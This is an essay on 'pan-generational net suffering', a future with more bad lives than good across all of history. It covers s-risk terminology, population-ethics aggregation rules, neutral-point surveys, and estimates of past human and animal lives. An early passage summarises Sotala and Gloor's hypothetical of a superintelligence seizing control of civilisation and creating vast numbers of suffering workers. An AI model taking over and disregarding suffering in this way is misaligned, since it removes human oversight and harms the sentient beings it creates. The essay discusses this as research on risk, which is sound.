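# Pan-generational net suffering: futures locked into more bad lives than good across all of history

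## Where the idea comes from and what it says

A pan-generational net suffering outcome is a possible history of the world in which bad lives outnumber good ones, counting everyone who ever lives. A life is bad if it contains more suffering than happiness, and good if the reverse is true. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor introduced the term in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) to describe a world that goes permanently wrong. Both worked at the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, that studies how to reduce suffering in the long run.

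In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, gains control of civilisation and pursues goals that give suffering no weight. It builds vast numbers of workers that can feel. Fear and distress are useful to the AI because they push a worker towards a specific response when something goes wrong. Joy mainly helps an individual build up its own skills and social ties, which is much less useful to an AI that wants to stay in control. The workers end up with plenty of misery and hardly any pleasure. Sotala and Gloor don't predict this, and the part about joy depends on a single psychological hypothesis about what emotions are for. But they note that such a world could qualify as pan-generational net suffering, which it would if the workers outnumbered everyone in all of history whose life was good.

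An AI in that position would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could be one too. The workers might be robots or digital minds. Digital minds run on a computer, either as emulations of human brains or as AIs, and may be capable of feeling. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less extreme level of AI than superintelligence, can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

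### Bostrom's grid and its empty column

The vocabulary goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which classed risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member would fare. Three scopes (personal, local and global) and two intensities (endurable and terminal) gave six categories. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential risks" and defined them as risks of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

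Even in the first version, the severity of a horror depended partly on whether it would end. "Terminal" meant more than death. Bostrom's examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade counted as endurable on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* presented a larger grid. Severity now ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which covers death and any permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. The paper also added two wider scopes, trans-generational for harms to many generations and pan-generational for harms to all, or almost all, future generations. The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are those that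 are at least crushing and at least pan-generational.

Bostrom added two more labels in brackets past that corner, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity, without giving an example of either. He explained in a note that, on some theories of value, a person can be in a state much worse than death, such as having a horrible incurable disease, so one could in principle extend the severity axis. He then set the possibility aside.

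In Sotala and Gloor's version of the grid, outcomes for a single person run from a stolen car (endurable) through death (terminal) to extended torture followed by death (hellish). Outcomes for the whole world run from a thinning ozone layer through extinction to a "global hellscape". As evidence that some outcomes are hellish, they cite a 2016 survey of seriously ill hospital patients, in which most respondents rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that such answers are guesses about conditions the respondents may not have experienced, but add that some people who do live with severe conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

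This is decent evidence about individuals, but it's harder to apply to civilisations. A patient can compare her own life with its ending, but a civilisation has no single life to compare, and some of its members may thrive while others are in agony. Without a rule for adding up lives, we can't use the analogy to judge which futures are worse than extinction.

### The calculus and the three outcomes

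Sotala and Gloor use about the simplest rule possible. A predominantly happy life scores +1, a person who never exists scores 0, and a predominantly unhappy life scores −1. If $G$ people have good lives and $B$ people have bad ones, the score is

$$G - B,$$

which is negative whenever $B > G$. An empty world scores 0, so a world with a negative score ranks below it. The rule ignores how good or bad each life is (other ways of totalling do better on that), and a mildly unhappy life counts the same as one of constant torture.

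The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever lived, not one that ends tomorrow. If the past has a balance of −10 and the future would add +5, history as a whole scores −5, but ending it now would leave the total at −10. A negative total over all of history therefore doesn't imply that extinction today would be an improvement.

The paper's broad category is the suffering risk, or s-risk, a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, and a history can fit one without fitting another.

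In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, part of a huge population at some time suffers far more than all life in Earth's history combined. Most lives may still be good. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala gave the example of one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. If every galaxy holds the same number of people, $n$, the score (good lives minus bad lives) is $+499n$.

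In a **net suffering outcome**, more people have bad lives than good ones at some point in time. Suppose six billion people in a generation have bad lives and four billion have good ones. If a generation's score is its number of good lives minus its number of bad ones, this generation scores −2 billion. The suffering is not astronomical in scale, and the situation may be temporary. If nine billion of the next ten billion people have good lives, that generation scores +8 billion, and the two together score +6 billion. Sotala and Gloor remark that, on many moral views, the bad generation would be worth avoiding but might be acceptable if it were necessary for a larger number of happy lives later.

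In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, bad lives outnumber good ones among everyone who ever lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that history up to some date contains 60 billion good lives and 50 billion bad ones. Another 20 billion people then live before humanity dies out, and 18 billion of them have bad lives. The final count is 62 billion good and 68 billion bad, a score of −6 billion. The later bad lives are far fewer than the earlier ones, so if they are about as painful, this isn't an astronomical suffering outcome, and the chance of it wouldn't meet the paper's definition of a suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor clearly have much larger futures in mind, but bad lives can outnumber good ones in a small future too.

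The total can be negative even if people with bad lives are never in the majority. Suppose good lives last 100 years and bad lives last ten, and that at every moment 100 people with good lives are alive alongside 50 people with bad ones. The score at any moment is +50. But over each century about 100 people live good lives and about 500 live bad ones, so the century's score is about −400. This can only happen when bad lives are shorter than good ones. If all lives are equally long, a negative total means that bad lives outnumber good ones at some moment. Sotala and Gloor's scenarios include lives of very unequal length, such as those of simulated people whom an AI might create for study and then destroy.

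### Two definitions in one paper

Bostrom used "pan-generational" for a harm that reaches nearly every future generation. Sotala and Gloor apply the word to a total across all of history, which a single populous generation of bad lives can make negative. The difference matters because they give two different definitions of their worst outcome.

The body of the paper describes a world "locked into conditions in which the balance would remain negative", even counting all the lives that will ever be lived, and adds that things would never get better. The paper's table of outcomes requires only that, of all the people who will ever live, more have lives filled mostly with suffering than lives filled mostly with happiness. The table does not mention lock-in.

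A history can meet the table's definition even if things get better and nobody is locked into anything. For example, a cruel empire of a trillion people, nearly all of them miserable, might collapse after one generation and be replaced by a free and happy population of one billion that lasts for ten generations. About ten billion good lives would follow about a trillion bad ones, so the total would be heavily negative if earlier history was small.

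The reverse can happen too. Suppose good lives have outnumbered bad ones by ten billion when a disaster leaves a remnant of one million people in permanent misery. If the remnant lasts a hundred generations, it adds at most 100 million bad lives, so good lives still outnumber bad ones. The remnant's condition is permanent and terrible, but it satisfies neither definition.

In the 2018 interview Sotala combined the two ideas, describing a scenario in which things don't get better and most lives across history turn out unhappy. That is probably the best reading of what the authors meant. On this reading, the idea has two parts, a negative total and a lasting condition, which need separate analysis because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, showing that a regime might last for a billion years doesn't show that life under it would be bad.

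### How many lives the future might hold

The parts do interact through population size. The more people who live after a condition becomes permanent, the less the earlier lives matter to the total.

Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. The first estimate is for digital minds, and one can reconstruct it from two figures that Bostrom reports in his 2013 paper. A star could power about $10^{42}$ computer operations per second, given very advanced nanotechnology, and a human brain performs about $10^{17}$, so one star could run about $10^{25}$ brains at once. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation already spread among the stars could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe relatively easily.

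Bostrom also gives totals over time. His most cautious total leaves out space travel and digital minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout, $10^{16}$ people could live for about a century each. Biological humans spread across the accessible universe could live at least $10^{34}$ years in total. With brain emulations, the figure rises to $10^{54}$ years of experience, or about $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length.

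These are estimates of how many lives the available matter and energy could support, not forecasts. Bostrom calls several of the inputs debatable. The largest estimates depend on technology that doesn't exist and on digital minds that can feel, since a computer that feels nothing adds neither a good life nor a bad one.

But the argument about totals doesn't need the biggest numbers. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared the possible history of civilisation on a habitable Earth to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed. If around $10^{16}$ people are still to come, the lives lived so far are a tiny share of the total, and unless future lives split almost evenly between good and bad, whichever kind is more common decides whether the total is positive or negative. Sotala and Gloor use the large numbers to argue that if even a small fraction of so many lives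 were hellish, the suffering would vastly exceed that of all past atrocities and natural disasters. Their argument is about astronomical suffering outcomes, because a small fraction of bad lives isn't enough for a pan-generational one.

### The label since 2017

It is unclear how widely other writers have adopted the label, though broader terms are easy to find. A search of one large preprint archive found no paper that uses the label, but this is only weak evidence that it is rare, because much of the discussion takes place in essays and on forums.

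The most common term seems to be "s-risk", though its meaning has shifted a little. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited in 2019) credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. Sotala and Gloor measured an s-risk against past suffering, but this essay measures it against the suffering one should expect in the future. If the future will contain immense suffering anyway, an event could cause more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be too small to count under the revised definition. The essay's example of an s-risk has $10^{25}$ unhappy beings in a future that already holds $10^{35}$ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes.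 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses "s-risks" for astronomical amounts of suffering, while *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses the narrower "AI suffering" for severe distress among vast populations of AIs. A future can fit any of these descriptions whether or not most of the lives in it are bad.

"Existential risk" is a broader term still. Sotala said in the interview that suffering risks are a subset of existential risks if humanity's potential means something like a civilisation of happy people, and that this is clearest when most people are suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay objects to grouping extinction with vast suffering, because many value systems would rank them very differently. The term is still in use, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes existential catastrophes by their effects on biological survival, civilisational capacity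 and meaningful human agency. A future could keep all three intact and still contain mostly bad lives, for instance if a comfortable human population shared it with a much larger number of suffering digital minds.

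## What makes the total negative

Sotala and Gloor's score, $G - B$, is a head count of good lives minus bad ones, so it ignores intensity. The obvious repair is to assign each person $i$ a number $w_i$ for lifetime welfare (positive for a good life, negative for a bad one, zero for a neutral one) and add the numbers up. For $N$ people, the welfare sum is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i.$$

Either the head count or the welfare sum can be negative while the other is positive. If 60 people have lives at −1 and 40 have lives at +10, the head count is −20 but the welfare sum is −60 + 400 = +340. If 90 people have lives at +1 and 10 have lives at −100, the head count is +80 but the welfare sum is 90 − 1,000 = −910.

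Suppose the average good life is worth $g$ and the average bad life $-b$. The sum is negative when bad lives make up more than $g/(g+b)$ of all lives. If good and bad lives are equally intense, that share is one half and the two rules agree. If good lives are worth +10 and bad ones −1, about 91% of lives would have to be bad. If good lives are worth +1 and bad ones −100, about 1% is enough.

The head count and the welfare sum can also have opposite signs when lives differ in length. In the earlier example, a century with 100 good lives of 100 years and 500 bad lives of ten years had a head count of −400. But if a good year is worth +1 and a bad year −1, the welfare sum is 10,000 − 5,000 = +5,000. For digital minds, it may be unclear how many lives to count. If a computer runs a mind for a year, deletes it and starts a fresh copy, that could be one life or two, but the welfare sum is the same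 either way.

People's judgments of such populations seem to fall between the two rules, but nearer the head count. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 356 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. On average, they wanted 82% to be happy when happiness was mild and suffering extreme, and 62% when happiness was extreme and suffering mild. Intensity affected the answers, but far less than it would if people were adding up welfare. If mild means 1 and extreme means 100, a welfare sum would require over 99% in the first case and only about 1% in the second.

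### Averages and critical levels

Dividing the sum by the number of people gives the all-time average, $\bar{w} = W/N$. Since $N$ is positive, the average always has the same sign as the sum. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) discusses compromises between the two, which multiply the average by a factor $f(N)$ so that the result can behave like a sum in small populations and like an average in large ones. This factor is always positive, so it can't change the sign either. The choice between totals and averages, which philosophers have argued over at length, therefore doesn't affect whether history as a whole is negative.

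The average has to be taken over everyone who ever lives, rather than over generations. Suppose one generation has ten people with welfare of +5 each, and the next has 1,000 people at −1 each. The average of the two generations' averages is +2, but total welfare is −950.

The average is also a poor guide to whether adding a life makes history worse. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) consider two people with welfare of 6 and −14. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average from −4 to about −3.3, even though the new life is bad and the total falls from −8 to −10. Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if that raised the average, though prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

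Critical-level views do change the sign. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds some critical level $\alpha$, which may be above zero. The total becomes

$$C_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - \alpha) = W - \alpha N.$$

With a critical level of 2, a world of 100 people, each with a welfare of +1, scores 100 − 200 = −100, even though nobody in it has a bad life.

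If we only add up welfare, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living outranks a smaller population of people whose lives are superb. Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion", and the reason for accepting a positive critical level is that it blocks this result by making lives just above zero lower the total. But it also leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the "sadistic conclusion", that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. With a critical level of 2, adding 100 people at +1 lowers the total by 100, while adding ten people at −5 lowers it by only 70. Bossert and colleagues show that, in a wide family of rules, any rule that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one, provided that inequalities within a given group stop mattering as the total population becomes very large. Blackorby and colleagues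 defend positive critical levels despite the sadistic conclusion.

Other views use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, analyses these views. If the range runs from 0 to 2, the 100 people at +1 score anything from +100 to −100, so the total has no definite sign.

A critical level is a bad fit for the idea of net suffering, whatever its merits in ethics, because the total could then be negative even if no one suffered.

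### Suffering that happiness cannot outweigh

In a plain welfare sum, one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering. Many people seem to think it takes more happiness than that. In another of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, 474 Americans considered a world where some people constantly felt as if they were falling in love and others as if they were being tortured. On average, they required about 76% of the people to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. They gave nearly the same answer, 75%, when asked about the share of happy moments within each life.

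Participants may have given each unit of suffering extra weight, or they may have thought torture was more intense than falling in love, in which case a plain sum could produce the same answer. The scale from −100 to +100 was partly meant to rule out the second explanation. With the scale, participants still wanted 72% of people to be happy when both feelings were extreme, and 65% when both were mild. If they took the scale at face value, the 72% figure corresponds to counting suffering about 2.6 times as heavily as happiness.

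Some rules build in such a priority by favouring the worst off. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, another rule that Bossert and colleagues cover, ranks lives from worst to best and gives each life a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before it. With a fraction of 0.9, the population with 60 lives at −1 and 40 at +10 scores about −9.8 instead of +340, because the good lives come last and get very little weight.

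Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism goes further than any finite weight. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines it as the view that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it and however good they are. Mogensen doesn't endorse the view, but derives it from two premises that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
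2. Any group of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only mildly bad.

The derivation also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent (if X ranks no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, then X ranks no lower than Z), and that unaffected people don't change the rankings. If one tortured life were no worse than some number $k$ of mildly bad lives, then $m$ tortured lives would be no worse than $mk$ mildly bad ones, for any $m$. This contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. By the second premise, some number of mildly bad lives outweighs all the good lives we might add. The tortured life is worse than that number of mildly bad lives, so it also outweighs the good lives.

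Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations doesn't help much, because a similar argument still shows that enough tortured lives outweigh any amount of happiness. One could reject the first premise and accept that a vast number of people whose lives are almost worth living is worse than ten billion people in unbroken agony. Or one could reject the second premise by giving each life a pair of numbers $(a, b)$, where $a$ measures deep goods such as autonomy or meaning and $b$ measures more trivial ones. We add the pairs and compare the totals by their first entries, using the second only to break ties. One life at (1, 0) and a billion lives at (0, −1) then total (1, −1,000,000,000), which ranks above (0, 0), so this world is good on balance even though bad lives outnumber good ones by a billion to one.

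Supporters of the threshold view often appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a blissful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen suspects that readers object to how the citizens use the child. He would not react the same way if she lived in a far-off country and the city's happiness did not depend on her misery. I think this explains the story's force. But in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding challenges opponents of the threshold view to explain in what sense one person's pleasure cancels another's pain at all, and Mogensen's explanation doesn't answer that.

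On a threshold view, "net" no longer means gains minus losses. We could write the total as a pair, with the number of lives below the threshold first, but a single such life would make the total negative, and no amount of happiness could bring it back to zero. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks whether extreme happiness for 99.999999% of $10^{32}$ people could justify extreme suffering for the remaining $10^{24}$. The head count is hugely positive, and so is the welfare sum unless the bad lives are about 100 million times as intense as the good ones. On the threshold view, the total is negative if even one of the bad lives falls below the threshold. If someone has already lived such a life, the all-time total is negative in every possible future, so we can't use the label to tell good futures from bad ones.

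### What fixes zero

All these rules depend on where zero lies. Blackorby and colleagues call a life neutral if it is as good as one in which the person has no experiences. They avoid comparing a life with never existing, because someone who never exists has no interests, so coming into existence can't make that person better off. In practice, this standard is close to asking whether people would prefer living their life to having no experiences. Under a second standard, the balance of feeling, a life is neutral if its happiness and suffering are equal. A third is life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going.

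The standards can conflict. A painter in chronic pain may feel bad most of the time, yet consider her life a success and be glad to live it. Her life is bad by the balance of feeling but good by the other two standards. Sotala and Gloor write of lives filled predominantly with suffering, which fits the balance of feeling best.

Small shifts in the neutral point, the wellbeing level that counts as zero, can have large effects on the total. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of someone who lives another 30 years at 7 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10. Those years count for 60 points if the neutral point is 5 and 150 if it is 2. For people at 4 out of 10, the same change turns each year from −1 to +2. Raising the neutral point by $c$ lowers a population's total by $c$ per person per year, so the total for all of history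 can change sign even if everyone's experiences stay the same.

### Trying to measure the neutral point

Dupret and Plant collected the survey evidence for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing. Several of the studies are unpublished.

| What the survey asked about | Neutral point (0–10) | Sample |
|---|---:|---|
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
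| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| The level at which people prefer being alive to being dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
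| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |

The average of the eight estimates is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. The weighted figure mostly reflects the survey of 1,800 people, which supplies two of the estimates and about 88% of the weight.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports the pilot behind the figures of 1.26 and 5.30, where changing the question moved the neutral point by about four points within one project. In the survey of 1,800 people, replacing death with non-existence raised the answer by only 0.15, so fear of dying and worry about family seem less likely to explain the low answers to questions about death. It seems more likely that people can be dissatisfied with life and still find it well worth living. Dupret and Plant suggest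 that the numbers could be reconciled if people expect a life at 2 out of 10 for satisfaction to be about neutral for happiness.

Both ends of the range have implications that are hard to accept. If the neutral point is 5, extending the lives of the many people who score below it would be bad for them. If it is 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because the scale has no scores below 0.

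Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked people about moments instead of whole lives. They contacted people at random times and asked whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing, if it would still get done and skipping had no bad consequences. The study is unpublished, but Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* quotes an account of it by the philosopher William MacAskill. The 8,500 respondents would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of them the bad outweighed the good. The sample leaned towards wealthier and better-educated people.

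A wish to skip something is weak evidence of suffering, though. People may skip a dull but painless train journey because they look forward to arriving. In a small pilot study that Vinding describes, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger instead sent students phone alerts at random times and asked whether they would relive the moment just before. On average, they judged 72% of the moments not worth reliving. Metzinger concedes that the data are not significant. People may also decline to repeat a pleasant moment simply because they have already had it.

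People also misremember how good or bad their lives have been. Vinding quotes the philosopher David Benatar's argument that people recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and so overrate their lives. But according to *How to quantify global human suffering?*, the 485 respondents in a pilot by the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering almost certainly overstated how long many kinds of suffering had lasted over a year. Yet their recollections also captured extreme suffering, which could matter most in a welfare sum. Ratings of the present moment may have missed it, presumably because few people answer surveys during the worst hours of their lives.

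### Different minds, mixed lives and infinite worlds

Even if we knew exactly where the neutral point was, we wouldn't know how to compare intensities between minds. Suppose there are 1,000 humans with lives at +5 and 1,000 digital minds with lives at −1, each measured on its own scale. If a unit means the same on both scales, the sum is +4,000. If one digital unit equals ten human units, the sum is −5,000. Nobody knows how to establish the correct ratio. The main advantage of a head count is that it requires only the sign of each life.

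Deciding whether a single life is good or bad already involves adding up its parts. Take someone who has 79 good years, each worth +1, and one year of torture. If the torture is worth −50, the life totals +29 and counts as good. If it is worth −100, the life totals −21 and counts as bad. Good and bad are also netted within a moment. Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad feeling, so a pang of sorrow within an agreeable experience doesn't count. Netting at each stage leaves out some of what people go through. If 100 people each spend 51% of their time mildly happy and 49% mildly unhappy, the number of good lives minus bad lives is +100, although nearly half of all their experience is bad.

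This also affects the threshold view. Mogensen applies the threshold to a person's lifetime welfare, so a year of torture in an otherwise wonderful life might not cross it. If the threshold applied to moments instead, an hour of torture could cross it.

The formulas above cover finite populations. If the universe contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the sum may be undefined. Suppose every life is worth +1 or −1. If we add good and bad lives alternately, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we add two good lives for every bad one, it grows without limit, and if we add two bad lives for every good one, it falls without limit. All three orderings eventually include every life. The average also depends on the order, tending to 0, +1/3 and −1/3 respectively. We have no basis in the lives themselves for choosing one order over another.

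Blackorby and colleagues defend a principle under which space colonists who have lost all contact with Earth can rank their own options without knowing how many people, if any, live there. In the same way, we could ignore infinitely many distant lives that we can't affect. This would let us rank our options, but the universe as a whole would still have no total. To call a total negative, we have to restrict the sum to a finite group, such as everyone descended from life on Earth or created by it, and assume that this group doesn't grow forever.

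### The version that holds up best

A simple sum of welfare across a finite population, with zero as the point where good and bad feelings balance, does best on these tests. It accounts for intensity and duration, doesn't depend on how we divide experience into lives, and is negative only if there is more suffering than happiness. Head counts ignore intensity, critical levels can make the total negative in a world without suffering, and thresholds don't allow happiness and suffering to be offset against each other.

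Nobody can measure this total, because that would require a common scale for happiness and suffering across very different kinds of mind. Adding lives together also assumes that one person's happiness can make up for another's agony, which supporters of the threshold view deny. And the total can be negative even when most people have good lives, unlike in the world Sotala and Gloor describe, where most people are miserable. For example, ninety people at +1 and ten at −100 add up to −910.

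For distant futures, we may only have enough evidence for a head count of good and bad lives. For example, we might have reason to think that most of an AI's workers would suffer without knowing how much. The clearest cases of pan-generational net suffering are therefore histories in which bad lives outnumber good ones and are at least as intense, because both the head count and the welfare sum are then negative.

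## Whose lives count, and what the total is so far

An all-time total includes everyone who has already lived, so any future starts from a balance that nobody can change. If only humans count, that balance covers roughly 100 billion past lives, which a few centuries or millennia of births could match. It covers vastly more lives if animals count too.

### How many people have lived

Most people quote a figure of 117 billion births by 2022, from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* The Bureau projects about 135 million more births a year until 2035, which brings the count to nearly 118 billion by late 2026.

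The demographers start with two people in 190,000 BCE, estimate the population at a handful of later dates, assume steady growth in between, and multiply the population by a birth rate. For more than 99% of that time, no demographic data exist. The demographers assume 80 births a year per 1,000 people before 1 CE and 60 from then until 1750. A high birth rate today is 35 to 45.

Those rates are probably too high. In a population of constant size, the yearly birth rate is one divided by life expectancy, so 80 births per 1,000 people implies a life expectancy of 12.5 years. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), an anonymous essay on the website Random Lives, objects that almost no documented population has had a life expectancy below 20 for long. Life expectancy was 20 to 25 years in Roman Egypt, whose census returns *Youth in the study of comparative physiology* calls probably the best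 demographic record from the ancient world. The essay assumes 24 years for farmers and 30 for hunter-gatherers, and estimates 66 billion births, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. Its author admits that the population figures before 10,000 BCE are mostly guesses by an AI model, but that period accounts for only about three billion of the births.

Child mortality supports the objection. In past societies, about half of all children died before the age of 15. If life expectancy was 12.5 years and the children who died had lived for three years on average, those who reached 15 must have died at about 22 on average, leaving them hardly any time to raise the next generation. Using a birth rate of 41 per 1,000 for the period up to 1750 cuts the Population Reference Bureau's total from 117 billion to about 77 billion.

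Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* treats 117 billion as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Older data, which date the start of humanity to 50,000 years ago, give 93 billion, and a cruder way of adding up the same data gives more than 140 billion.

### Were most human lives good?

The estimate that half of all children died comes from Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), which combines evidence from burial sites, parish registers and studies of hunter-gatherers. The share was similar almost everywhere. It was 49% on average across 17 hunter-gatherer societies, and about half in Iron Age Mallorca and eighteenth-century Bavaria. Around a quarter of newborns died in their first year. These figures are probably underestimates, because people often didn't record infant deaths and small bones decay quickly. Today about 4% of children die before 15.

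The Population Reference Bureau estimates that 102 billion people were born before 1850. At the 50% rate, a bit more than 50 billion of them died as children. With the lower estimate of births, the number is closer to 24 billion.

An early death doesn't make a life bad, though. A baby who is ill from birth and dies within a week has probably suffered more than it has enjoyed, but a child who dies of a fever at seven may have had seven mostly happy years. Even if all of those 51 billion short lives were bad, they would make up slightly less than half of the 117 billion. Bad lives would outnumber good ones if another eight billion of the remaining 66 billion were also bad.

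These deaths affect the welfare sum much less. If life expectancy was 24 and the half who died young lived three years on average, the other half lived 45 years on average. Those who died young then account for only about 6% of all years lived. But their deaths also hurt the survivors. In one Bavarian village, married women had 5.6 children on average and lost 2.8 of them.

So the question is mostly about adults, and we can only ask adults who are alive now. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports life ratings from 147 countries on a scale from 0 to 10. National averages run from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan. If the neutral point is 2.8, the average of the survey estimates in the previous section, only Afghanistan's average falls below it. If it is 5, the averages of 46 countries do, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria.

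Surveys that ask about feelings give fairly positive results. Helliwell and colleagues find that people report laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting more than twice as often as worry, sadness and anger. But the answers are yes-or-no, so a pleasant chat counts as much as a day of grief. According to Gallup's *State of the World’s Emotional Health 2026* (2026), 38% of people in 2025 had felt worry during a lot of the previous day and 33% had felt physical pain, both well above their 2006 levels. Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* classes a median of only 7% of adults per country as "suffering" in 2024, but that category includes only people who rated both their present life and their expected future at 4 or below.

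Most living adults therefore probably have good lives, unless the neutral point is near 5. Poorer people in the past were not necessarily less satisfied in proportion to their poverty. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) found what its title describes. *Happy without money*, a study of communities in two countries, found the highest satisfaction where people used money least, at levels comparable to those of rich countries. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier reports of high wellbeing among the Inuit, the Maasai and the Amish. *Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, and cautions that questions about happiness may not translate well between cultures.

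These surveys miss most of the people who count toward the total. Random Lives estimates that hunter-gatherers from before the end of the last ice age make up about 5% of everyone who has ever lived, and people alive today nearly 13%. Around 70% were born between 10,000 BCE and 1800, when most people were farmers, many of them serfs or slaves. No one surveyed them, and neither a present-day Finn nor a present-day forager is a good proxy for a medieval peasant. The surveys also cover only people aged 15 and over, so they leave out the half who died as children. Given these gaps, the human total could be positive or negative.

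### Offsetting a bad human past

Suppose bad human lives have outnumbered good ones by 50 billion so far. If 117 billion people have been born, there have been about 83.5 billion bad lives and 33.5 billion good ones. If 66 billion have been born, there have been 58 billion bad lives and 8 billion good ones, so such a large deficit is harder to believe under the lower estimate of births.

If $b$ people are born each year and a share $p$ of them have good lives, the balance improves by $b(2p - 1)$ a year, because each bad life cancels a good one. A deficit of $D$ lives then disappears after

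$$T = \frac{D}{b(2p-1)} \text{ years.}$$

Assuming a round 125 million births a year, a deficit of 50 billion takes 400 years to cancel if every new life is good. If 80% are good, the yearly gain is 100 million minus 25 million, or 75 million, and it takes about 670 years. If 60% are good, it takes 2,000 years, and if 50% are good, the deficit never shrinks.

This total counts every life equally, however intense its suffering or happiness. If past bad lives were ten times as intense as future good ones, the welfare sum would take about ten times as long to recover as the head count, or longer if the past's good lives were no more intense than the future's. Even so, the deficit is small compared with the number of people who might yet live. In Bostrom's cautious scenario, where $10^{16}$ people live on Earth over the next billion years, only 50.00025% of them would need good lives to offset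 the past's surplus of 50 billion bad lives.

### Counting the animals

Animals belong in the total if they can feel. Charles Darwin devoted a book to their emotions in 1872, but the subject received little attention in the heyday of behaviourism, a school of psychology that avoided talk of inner states (Veit 2025, *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*). Scientific interest has grown steadily in recent decades.

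Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine-tenths of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that farms killed about 124 billion fish in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. Farmed shrimp and other crustaceans probably add several hundred billion more. Even without the crustaceans, farms kill more animals in a year than the number of humans ever born.

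Most chickens raised for meat grow fast and live in crowded sheds for around six weeks, so they probably have bad lives. A cow that grazes outdoors for most of its life may well have a good one. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy (2022) calls factory farming and the suffering of wild animals the largest sources of disvalue today, and argues that human progress may not carry over to animals or digital minds because much of it has benefited only a narrow range of beings.

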